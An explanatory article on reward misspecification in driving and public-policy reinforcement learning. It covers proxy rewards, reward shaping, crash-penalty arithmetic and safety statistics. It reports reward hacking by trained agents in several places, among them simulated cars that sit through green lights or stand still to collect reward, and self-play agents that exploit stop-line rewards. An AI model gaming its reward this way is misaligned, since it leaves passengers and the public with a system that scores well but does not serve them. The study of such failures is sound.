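# Reward misspecification in high-stakes domains: autonomous driving and policy design

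## Reward functions, proxies and the ways they go wrong

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the quantity that an automated system maximises and what its designers want from it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Someone has to decide how to assign those numbers. This is easy in chess, where a win can earn one point and a loss none. There is no agreed way to score driving through a city or managing a country's epidemic, and a badly chosen score in either field can lead to deaths.

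### One trip in a driverless taxi

Suppose a driverless taxi is taking a passenger to a railway station. The car's *state* at any moment consists of its position and speed, the lane it occupies, and the vehicles and people around it. It takes an *action*, such as braking a little or steering left. It chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*, a technical term unrelated to public policy. After each action, the *reward function* gives the car a numerical reward, perhaps a small positive one for progress along the route and a large negative one for hitting something. The whole trip is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, averaged over the trips the car might face.

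Many designers also give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, once for every step of delay, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The choice of γ can greatly change how much a reward counts, even when the passenger's wishes stay the same. If the taxi makes one decision a second and earns 100 points on arrival, 600 steps away, those points are worth about 0.24 at departure with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 55 with 0.999.

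Engineers who don't use reinforcement learning face the same problem. A conventional motion planner compares possible paths using a cost function and picks the one with the lowest cost, and a cost is just a negative reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) relates rewards to costs in control theory, utilities in utility theory and fitness in evolutionary algorithms, all of which rank one way of behaving above another. Any performance metric does this too, so a company that releases whichever version of its software has the fewest emergency stops per thousand miles has, in effect, chosen a reward function, even if people do the optimising. Better optimisation doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

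### The true reward and its stand-in

The *true reward* is the objective that the designers or stakeholders want to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down. For the taxi, it would cover safe arrival, travel time, comfort and obedience to the law, as well as effects on people who never chose to take part, such as cyclists, residents and passengers in other cars. No instrument measures all of that, so designers optimise a *proxy reward*, which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe as easier to measure or optimise than the true reward.

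Misspecification is the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that exploits this gap, scoring well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. If the taxi earns a point for every metre it drives without a collision, circling the ring road twice before heading for the station is reward hacking. A gap can exist without being exploited, because the agent may be too weak to find the exploit or the exploit may not increase its proxy reward. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, four of nine deliberately misspecified proxies did not reduce the true reward.

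Reward hacking is easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define this as a program competently pursuing an undesired goal that produced good results in training. Suppose the taxi's reward function correctly rewards delivering passengers to the entrance they asked for, but everyone in the training city asked for the main entrance. The car may learn to always go to the main entrance. In a new city, it could then drive well but leave a wheelchair user at the foot of a staircase when she had asked for the side door with the lift. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simpler example, in which an agent still avoids obstacles skilfully but navigates to the wrong place.

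Incompetence is another kind of failure. If a taxi that has never encountered snow weaves when snow covers the lane markings, the weaving serves no goal, right or wrong.

Calculating the return that the reward function gives to the bad trip helps to tell the cases apart. If the return is high, the reward function is at fault. If it is low and the driving was skilful, the agent has probably learned the wrong goal. If it is low and the driving was clumsy, the agent can't handle the task. Knox and colleagues include a version of this test among eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. They suggest that when trained agents show a pattern of bad behaviour, designers check whether the reward encourages it.

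Failures of competence and failures of reward need different fixes. More training on snow helps a car that weaves because it hasn't learned to drive in snow. It doesn't correct a car that circles the ring road because its reward favours doing so, and may let that car keep circling in winter. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that when an agent plans with a learned model of the world, improving the model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the reward it plans with is biased, a better model lets it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

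### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors.

In *misweighting*, the proxy and the true reward include the same outcomes but give them different weights. Suppose a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and uses hard acceleration as a sign of emissions. If the designer gives acceleration too little weight, commutes will be short but emissions will be too high. In public policy, an epidemic planner has the same problem if it counts both illness and economic damage but gives illness too little weight.

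An *ontological* error replaces the quantity that matters with a different one under the same name. Congestion, for example, can mean a long average commute or a low average speed. A controller can raise the average speed on a motorway by holding a few cars on the slip road, which gives the people in those cars a very long commute. For public policy, Pan and colleagues give the example of an epidemic planner whose true reward includes economic, health and political costs, while its proxy ignores the political cost. This doesn't fit their definition well, because nothing has replaced the political cost. It could equally be called misweighting with a weight of zero, and Knox and colleagues treat missing attributes as a separate fault. An education ministry that uses exam results as its measure of learning would be a clearer example.

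A reward function has a *scope* error when it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A city that can't afford to monitor speeds on every road might monitor only the highways, and improving those speeds could push congestion onto local streets. A health ministry that counted epidemic deaths only in hospitals could improve its figures by leaving dying patients in care homes.

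The categories are not sharply separated, but sorting errors this way helps identify what kind of work a repair would take. More sensors and a bigger budget can often fix a scope error. A disagreement over weights is usually about values, and more measurement will not settle it.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, underlies all of these. It says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The four harmless proxies above suggest that this is too strong if taken literally. The law is better read as a warning that a proxy may track the true reward well under ordinary behaviour but stop doing so once something optimises it hard.

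### What makes a domain high-stakes

When a reward is misspecified in a video game, the designer loses a training run, fixes the reward and starts again. Designers can't simply start again in driving or public policy, for reasons that compound one another.

In driving and policy design, much of the harm is irreversible, and the outcomes that matter most are rare or late. Nearly every trip ends without a crash, whether the driving policy is good or mediocre, so crash counts give a learning algorithm very little information. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of how researchers refine driving models after their initial training, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that routine scenes tend to give every candidate behaviour nearly the same reward, which leaves the learner with almost no signal. The problem is worse for governments. Pan and colleagues observe that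 in applications such as traffic control or epidemic response, designers may see the true reward only occasionally or never.

A car's driving also has to satisfy many parties. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, residents and society at large, and the weight each deserves may vary by region. In 2021 they had found no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches these parties' interests. Developers mostly judged a reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent did.

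That leaves little room for trial and error, because on a public road a flaw in the reward may first show up as a crash. Simulators help only to the extent that they reproduce the failures that matter. Yang and colleagues report that tests on real vehicles remain scarce and are hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and metrics differ.

### Where reward functions enter real driving systems

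A lot of the published work on reinforcement learning for driving is done entirely in simulation. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that all use the same open-source simulator, CARLA. Companies that put vehicles on roads disclose less, but their disclosures show that they use reward functions in three ways.

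One job of a reward function is to choose the vehicle's path as it drives. Aurora, which builds self-driving trucks, uses a planner that proposes many behaviours and ranks them, many times a second. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that the ranking comes from a reward learned from expert human driving. The algorithm searches for the reward that would make the experts' choices most probable. Engineers then add fixed rules for situations too rare for the data to cover, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down the interstate. The robotaxi developer Motional had a similar design in early 2025, with a ranker that weighs safety, comfort and human-likeness, according to Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*. Learning a reward from people avoids some of the guesswork of writing one by hand, but the learned reward still depends on whose driving the company records.

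Reward functions also shape the driving model before it reaches the road. Developers usually begin with imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded human driving, and then fine-tune with rewards. Hu describes explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obedience to traffic rules at this stage. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in simulation in which the robotaxi company's driving software receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Neither company gives the weights. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes some in a 2026 guide to fine-tuning its Alpamayo driving models: 1 for progress, −10 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road and −0.01 for distance from a reference path. NVIDIA offers these as a simple first reward, and nothing in the guide suggests that a commercial fleet relies on them. The guide advises developers to add terms for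 whatever failures they see in simulation. Knox and colleagues warn against a similar practice, tuning the reward until the agent behaves, because each patch can have consequences nobody has examined.

A reward can influence a car even if the car's own network never trained on it. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents a 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, as a teacher for the smaller models that run on board. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the ride-hailing company Bolt has picked Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, with data collection due to start in Madrid in 2027. Tesla's account of its own system is less clear. *Article 39*, its page on how its supervised driving software conflicts with an existing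 regulation, attributes the car's behaviour to imitation of good human drivers and its path to a "continuous probabilistic optimization", but doesn't name the quantity being optimised.

In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe researchers who use the score from a standard evaluation benchmark directly as the training reward. The score combines collision avoidance, comfort, progress and similar items. After such training, a higher score may mean that the model drives better or only that it has learned to score well on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues warn that a combined score can rise because the model exploits one easy component, and note that researchers usually set the weights by hand.

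*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares open-loop tests, which score a planned path against a recording, with closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next. A planner fine-tuned on a seemingly reasonable reward for its planned trajectory had the best open-loop score but the lowest closed-loop success rate of the versions compared. When the same fine-tuning started from the planner as originally released, it reduced closed-loop success from 82.2% to 62.6%. With a reward that also took into account the car's own motion after it carried out the plan, the success rate was 84.8%. These results cover one planner on one set of tests, and closed-loop success is itself a proxy for good driving.

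Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a "Critic", a separate AI system that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road, so that the driving software does not evaluate itself. Another onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. But the separation is only partial, because according to an earlier description by Waymo, the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so all three could plausibly share its blind spots.

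### Reinforcement learning in government

There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning is currently used in public policy. The policymaker in Pan and colleagues' work is a program in a simulator that tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules for an artificial population based on data from Austin, Texas. The paper doesn't survey governments, so it can't settle whether any national or local government already lets a reinforcement learner set rules for real people. Governments face the proxy problem even without reinforcement learning, because a ministry that sets a measurable target and rewards officials for hitting it is also optimising a proxy.

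## How driving rewards weigh a collision against a finished trip

Driving researchers write their objectives as formulas, which governments seldom do, so anyone can work out from a published reward function how much progress offsets one crash. Knox and colleagues did this for the research literature. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so the team wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

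A reward function that fails any of the first five of their eight sanity checks has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning sign.

| Check | What a failure looks like | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward favours a style of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the eight examined closely gave a guarantee |
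| Preference ordering | A plainly worse trip gets the higher return | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a way the reward encourages | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward | All 10 failed |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
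| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem specification | 9 of 10 failed |

### A crash halfway or a parked car

The preference test compares the return for driving well until a crash halfway to the destination with the return for never leaving the parking space. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allow the comparison (a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth paper's task), and seven of those nine assign the crash the higher return.

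The paper that introduced the CARLA simulator uses a reward of one point for every metre travelled towards the goal, with small adjustments for speed, collision damage and straying onto the pavement or into the other lane. Knox and colleagues estimate that a 1 km trip ending in a total wreck after 500 metres returns about 501 points, while a car that stays parked gets zero. In the wrecked car's total, leaving the lane subtracts 2 points and the damage subtracts 0.00002.

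One of the seven failures should be exempt because it comes from a paper about a car-racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world safety standards. Without it, six of the remaining eight fail.

A reward function that fails this test can still teach a car to avoid crashes, because finishing a trip usually returns more than crashing partway through. In the CARLA example, a finished trip is worth 1,003 points, about twice as much as the crash. If braking in time sacrifices almost no reward, the agent has a strong incentive to learn to brake. Problems arise when caution reduces progress, because the reward function then determines how much crash risk is worth taking.

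### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Suppose a car can either stay parked or drive, and driving ends in a finished trip with probability p and in a crash with probability 1 − p. If a crash earns less reward than parking, and parking earns less than a finished trip, there is one value of p, called the *indifference point*, at which driving and parking have the same expected reward. Driving has the higher expected reward only when p is above that point.

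Take a 10 km trip that earns 100 points for progress, spread evenly along the route. A crash costs a penalty P, so a trip that ends in a crash halfway returns 50 − P. Parking earns 0. Setting the gamble equal to parking gives

0 = 100p + (50 − P)(1 − p), so p/(1 − p) = (P − 50)/100.

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the number of finished trips for each crash. To turn it into a distance, Knox and colleagues add half a trip, for the ground covered before the crash, and multiply by the length of the route:

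km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × 10 = P/10.

The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so driving breaks even with parking when the car earns as many points between crashes as it loses in a crash. With P = 20, the crashed trip still returns 30 points, so driving scores higher than parking even if the car crashes on every trip. With P = 1,000, driving breaks even at one crash per 100 km. A designer who wants no more than one crash per million km needs P = 10 million.

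The same penalties affect decisions during a trip. Halfway along this route, the taxi might reach a junction where a parked lorry blocks the view. Crossing could earn it the remaining 50 points, while giving up earns nothing more. For a crash penalty P, crossing has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a crash is below 50/(50 + P). That limit is 71% for P = 20, about 5% for P = 1,000, and five in a million for P = 10 million. If the taxi could also wait or take another street, it would accept less risk, by an amount that depends on how heavily the reward penalizes delay.

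None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's. Knox and colleagues based this comparison on the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, and assumed that being over the legal alcohol limit multiplies the risk by 37. The most cautious reward function, from the 2019 paper *LeTS-Drive*, has its indifference point at 1.02 km per collision. A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still meet that standard. (The survey's appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, apparently leaving out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The reward as described gives about −2,342, which leads to the published 1.02 km.) The only other reward function that passes the preference test, from a 2018 paper on crossing junctions with a blocked view, has its indifference point at 0.11 km. The teenage benchmark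 is rough, but even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, the most cautious reward function would still be too lenient by a factor of 200.

Time limits can change these figures even if the collision penalty stays the same. In the junction paper, the car gains 1 point for a successful crossing, loses 10 for a collision, and loses 0.01 every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues analysed the version with a clear view, where an episode lasts at most 20 seconds, so a car that never moves loses 1 point. With a blocked view, the limit is 60 seconds and the motionless car loses 3 points. If their other assumptions stay the same, the indifference point falls to about 0.05 km per collision, which means the reward favours driving over standing still at a higher crash rate when the view is blocked.

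Rewarding only arrival would make the preference test easy to pass. If the 10 km trip earned all 100 points at the destination, a crash halfway would return −P, which is worse than parking for any penalty above zero. But the indifference point would become P/10 + 5 km, so with a penalty of 20, driving would still score as well as parking at one crash every 7 km. Knox and colleagues illustrate another drawback of rewarding partial progress with two ride services. One always drops its passengers halfway, and the other cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both make the same average progress, but the second is clearly better for a commuter.

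All these calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. With discounting, the accepted risk would also depend on how soon a crash might come, since a penalty a minute away counts for much less than progress in the next second. The calculations also rely on estimated speeds and route lengths. Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall picture, which is plausible given how wide the gaps are.

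### Why researchers keep the penalty small

A collision penalty of 10 million points can stop a car from learning to drive at all. At the start of training, the agent steers more or less at random. If it crashes every half kilometre, it earns about 5 points for progress before each crash and then loses 10 million. It soon learns that staying still is best and stops gathering the experience it needs to learn anything better, whereas a small penalty keeps it moving.

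Knox and colleagues accept that a car may learn to stay parked to avoid crashes. One of the ways they suggest around this is to start training from a policy that already drives well, as companies do when they begin by imitating human drivers. But parking still scores better if that policy crashes every 10,000 km and the reward favors driving only when crashes are at least a million km apart.

The other suggestion is to raise the penalty gradually. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes every 50 km can learn with P = 400, because driving then breaks even at one crash every 40 km. As the car improves, the designer raises P until it reaches its true value. The lower penalty is a temporary training aid, and the objective stays fixed. A car that never becomes safe enough to drive ends up parked, which is the right result.

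This is better than keeping the penalty small permanently, because the right training penalty depends on how well the car currently drives, while the risk society will accept does not. But Knox and colleagues only argue for it and report no experiment. They leave it to future work to show that an agent can learn from a reward that passes their first three checks.

### Extra reward for good habits

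Designers can make learning easier with a small collision penalty or with *reward shaping*, which adds reward for behaviour they think will help. A car that gets a reward only on arrival may drive for thousands of episodes before it arrives by luck, so the designer also rewards it for staying in the middle of the lane. In other papers in the survey, designers rewarded overtaking and keeping a distance from other vehicles, or penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and having the indicator on.

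Each of these habits is usually part of good driving, but sometimes it makes driving worse. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give a wobbling cyclist more room. The racing-game paper reported a milder problem of this kind, in which cars took poor racing lines partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track. This is the survey's only example of a learnable loophole.

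In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained agents in CARLA with the reward from Roach, a popular reinforcement-learning planner. This reward includes a term for driving at the desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car keeps collecting reward while it waits. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some agents learned to sit through the green to wait for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably because that made them more likely to catch the red.

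Some forms of shaping guarantee *policy invariance*, which means that the extra reward doesn't change which policies are best. The classic method, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. If the taxi's potential is minus its distance from the station in kilometres, and there is no discounting, driving one kilometre closer earns 1 point and driving back loses it. A taxi that circles the ring road therefore gains nothing.

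Over a whole trip, the extra rewards add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the intermediate potentials cancel. The guarantee therefore holds only if every way of ending the trip has the same potential. A taxi that crashes halfway then loses the points it gained for getting there. With an ordinary progress reward, the taxi keeps those points, which is why so many reward functions rank crashing above staying parked.

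Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and consider two more arguable. None of the eight papers in this group that they examined closely separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed any guarantee, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping at all. Most compared their trained policies using measures other than return. When such a policy crashes often, it is hard to tell whether the problem is the reward itself or how well the policy optimised it.

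### Tuning until the car behaves

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all described much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

Tuning reward weights after watching an agent can overfit them to the learning algorithm and training runs, often short, used for the tuning. A team may then train for much longer with the chosen reward, or pass it on to others who use a different algorithm, when nobody has checked what the reward encourages under those conditions. Tuning can also make comparisons unfair, since a reward tuned to suit one algorithm gives it an advantage over others. Knox and colleagues do consider it legitimate to revise a reward after watching an agent in some cases, such as when a designer is adjusting a separate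 shaping term or has realised that the reward measures the wrong outcome.

Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of tuning rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and others studied those consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their computer experiments confirmed that a reward function can overfit to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. They then observed experienced practitioners designing rewards and again found signs of overfitting. The practitioners tended to score each action by how good it was in each situation. A learning algorithm maximises the total over the whole episode, so scores that look sensible individually can together specify the wrong task.

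The results from Jaeger and colleagues fit this pattern, although they weren't studying how people tune rewards. They trained agents with the Roach reward and with a much simpler one of their own, and varied the number of samples per update. They evaluated the agents using CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. With 256 samples, the agents trained with the Roach reward scored 34 and those trained with the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 samples, the scores were 2 and 38. On many routes the agent trained with the Roach reward had stopped driving, because it earned enough reward by standing still in the right place and facing the right way. A team that compared the two rewards only at 256 samples would have chosen the Roach reward, even though it did far worse at 1,024.

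### A simpler reward and the same two tests

Jaeger and colleagues base their own reward on route completion. The car earns one point for each percent of the route it completes, up to 100. Lesser faults, such as speeding, multiply what it earns at that moment by a factor below 1. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode, so the car can earn nothing more, and deducts one point. Because the total is limited, the car cannot accumulate reward by waiting at a traffic light.

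The design also sensibly penalises a crash more than any lesser fault. A car that crashes loses the reward for the rest of the route plus one point, while a lesser fault loses it at most the reward for the rest of the route. If the car has to break the speed limit to avoid a collision, speeding therefore earns more reward than crashing.

However, this reward fails the preference test. A crash halfway returns 50 − 1 = 49 points and parking returns 0, so there is no indifference point here either. The benchmark's routes are 1 to 2 km long. On a 2 km route the car earns 50 points per kilometre, so the final penalty would have to be 50 million instead of 1 for the car to accept no more than one crash per million km. Jaeger and colleagues explain that they keep the penalty small so that, early in training, the agent isn't punished for starting to drive, which could teach it not to move. Ending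 the episode also discourages crashes, but less and less as the car nears its destination. The car loses 101 points if it crashes at the start of the route and 2 if it crashes with one percent left.

After 300 million training samples, the planner crashed much less than earlier ones. Its collision rate on the benchmark was 0.01 for pedestrians and 0.36 for vehicles, compared with 0.45 and 2.42 for Roach as originally configured. Its driving score was 64, against Roach's 22. A planner with hand-written rules scored higher, at 73, but it had access to information about the test scenarios that a real car wouldn't have.

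These results suggest that a reward can produce careful driving without passing both tests. In a simulator where a competent car can usually avoid a collision without giving up much, the reward only has to score finishing above crashing. But the tests concern whether the car should set out at all when it can't make the trip safely, and the benchmark never offers that choice. The choice matters a great deal on a real road in freezing fog. The planner also received perfect information about its surroundings, and Jaeger and colleagues leave the transfer to real cars for future work.

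### Learning from copies of itself

Another approach is to train on a much larger scale. In *self-play*, copies of the same learning agent drive many of the vehicles in a simulation and learn from encountering one another. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator that can generate 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The agent trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and no human data. The paper reports that the agent then averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents, which would be about 4.6 million km at an average speed of 30 km/h.

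That figure describes how the trained policy drives in simulated traffic. It doesn't show the reward's indifference point, because a strong learner can crash very rarely even under a lenient reward if the simulation makes crashes easy to avoid.

Training at scale doesn't remove the need to get the reward right. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on GIGAFLOW's ideas, aimed at eventually driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The agents learned to turn from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions in specially constructed scenarios. But they also hacked their reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They performed worse than GIGAFLOW on two benchmarks.

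A risk specific to self-play is that an agent trained only with copies of itself may rely on every other driver to give way as it would. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained to maximise reward through self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it adds a reward for human-like driving, supplied by a separate large model.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds recorded human driving to self-play training. In tests among simulated vehicles, agents trained on 100 maps without human data caused a collision in 28.9% of cases. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on 10,000 maps without human data helped more than either, lowering the rate to 3.2%. Human examples can evidently make up for some of what a reward leaves out, at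 least when training is limited, but more of them isn't always better.

### Two rewards for one car

*CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate rewards to fine-tune driving models that have already learned by imitation. The first reward scores many possible paths over the next two seconds, divided into 20 steps, using a rough prediction of what other vehicles will do. A path can earn up to 8 points per step for progress. It loses 40 to 60 points for its first collision, depending on speed, and 40 for running a red light.

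The preference test also applies on this scale. A path that makes full progress for one second and then hits something at speed returns 80 − 60 = 20 points, if progress stops there and discounting is ignored. A path that stays put and breaks no rules returns 0, so the first reward ranks the crash above staying put. A path that travels at half speed for the full two seconds without hitting anything returns 80, more than either.

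The second reward depends on what happens after the car carries out its chosen path in the simulator. It subtracts 5 points for a collision and 2 for a red-light violation, and adds nothing for progress. A finished trip and a safely parked car both return 0, so if this were the only reward, no finished trip could justify any risk of a crash. The reward also penalises the car for dawdling when the way is clear and it should go, to stop it from sitting still.

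CRAFT combines a reward that tolerates too much risk with one that tolerates almost none. The amount of risk the combination accepts isn't fixed, because the method rescales the scores of the possible paths at every moment according to how widely they vary. The same collision can therefore weigh more in one situation than in another. Rescaling may help the model learn, but a regulator couldn't use the published weights to calculate how many kilometres of progress the system trades for a crash.

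The second reward improved results on Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA scenarios. For one of the three models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned, the driving score rose from 66.4 to 68.4 without the second reward and to 71.1 with it. The share of scenarios the model completed successfully rose from 45.5% to 48.2% without it and to 50.5% with it, but the model's success at merging into traffic fell from 43.8% to 40.0%. Chen and colleagues ran each main test with a single random seed on a modified version of the benchmark, so the smaller differences could be noise.

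### Limits and rankings in place of penalties

Instead of choosing the collision penalty P directly, a designer can set a crash limit, for example by asking for as much progress as possible with no more than one crash per million km. A standard algorithm finds the penalty by raising it while the agent's crash rate is above the limit and lowering it when the rate is comfortably below. The designer chooses the limit, which the public can understand and argue about.

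The crash rate is hard to measure. A simulated car would have to drive about 3 million km without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once per million km. GIGAFLOW shows that simulators can cover such distances, but the accuracy of the estimate would depend on how realistically the simulator models other drivers and rare events.

Engineers also use hard limits while the car is driving. Aurora's fixed rules and Waymo's checks on each proposed path can reject an action however well it scores. These limits can only prevent dangers that someone specified in advance, and if they reject every path the car generates, it must still take some action.

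Under ranked rules, no amount of progress can make up for an injury. The planner compares possible actions first by the harm they might do to people, then by damage to property, then by traffic violations, and considers progress only to break a tie. But every trip carries some risk of injury and a parked car carries almost none, so a strict ranking would keep the car parked permanently. To get it moving, the designer has to treat risks below some threshold as zero. Choosing that threshold, like choosing P, means deciding how many crashes are acceptable.

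## Stand-ins for driving safety, and what a crash record omits

Road deaths are rare, which limits their use for training or testing a self-driving car, even though everyone agrees that they are bad and they seldom go unrecorded. In the first half of 2026, the United States had about 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to federal estimates reported in FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026). The agent in GIGAFLOW, the self-play simulator, trained on 1.6 billion km of driving, or about a billion miles. A car that killed people at the American rate would cause around ten deaths over that distance, so if the reward depended only on deaths, the agent would have had about ten events to learn from.

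### How many miles without a death

Deaths are also a poor test of a finished car. Suppose a fleet causes λ deaths per mile on average, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no deaths in n miles is then e^(−λn). A death-free record rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore given by

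e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

A fleet has to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show that it causes fewer than 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. The required distance grows as human drivers improve. One death in the fleet also raises it, from 294 million miles to 465 million, because the upper bound on the fleet's death rate is then about 4.74 divided by the miles driven.

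Measuring a fleet's death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and cause about 96 deaths, before anyone could estimate its rate to within 20%. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 400 years to cover that distance, compared with 12.5 years for the 275 million miles needed to show that the rate is below the limit.

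Waymo's fleet is now much larger than that. It added about 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. The 8.8 billion miles would still take 44 years, and the company would change its software many times in that period.

The formula also shows how little a clean record can prove. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no fatal crashes in federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in that period, so the upper bound is 3 deaths per 50 million miles, or 6 per 100 million, almost six times the national rate. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars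 weren't using. Even after 271 million miles, Waymo does not have enough data to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

One objection to Kalra and Paddock is that they treat mileage as the only evidence of a car's safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's post to a mailing list, points out that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and that safe miles add to the confidence those precautions justify. This can reduce the number of miles needed. But the post accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Two people who disagree about the engineering may therefore still disagree after 100 million safe miles.

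### Near misses and hard braking

Because deaths are rare, engineers use *surrogate measures*, early or frequent measurements that help predict a late or rare outcome. Near misses are an obvious example. In the 100-Car Study, researchers at Virginia Tech recorded ordinary drivers around Washington, DC for about a year and found 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues reported in 2010 that the frequencies of crashes and near-crashes were strongly related. But most of the crashes were minor, so this is better evidence about crashes than about injuries.

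*Time to collision* (TTC) is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. When one car follows another, it is the gap d divided by the closing speed:

TTC = d / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front).

If the gap between two cars is 20 metres and the rear car is 10 metres per second faster, the time to collision (TTC) is 2 seconds. Engineers typically count how often the TTC falls below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds.

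A car can do well on this measure by tailgating. If it follows five metres behind a lorry and both are travelling at 100 km/h, its closing speed is zero and its TTC is infinite, although it would hit the lorry if the lorry braked hard. TTC also doesn't measure severity. A TTC of two seconds is much less dangerous at walking pace than at motorway speed.

*Post-encroachment time* (PET) applies when two paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other reaching it:

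PET = arrival time of the second − departure time of the first.

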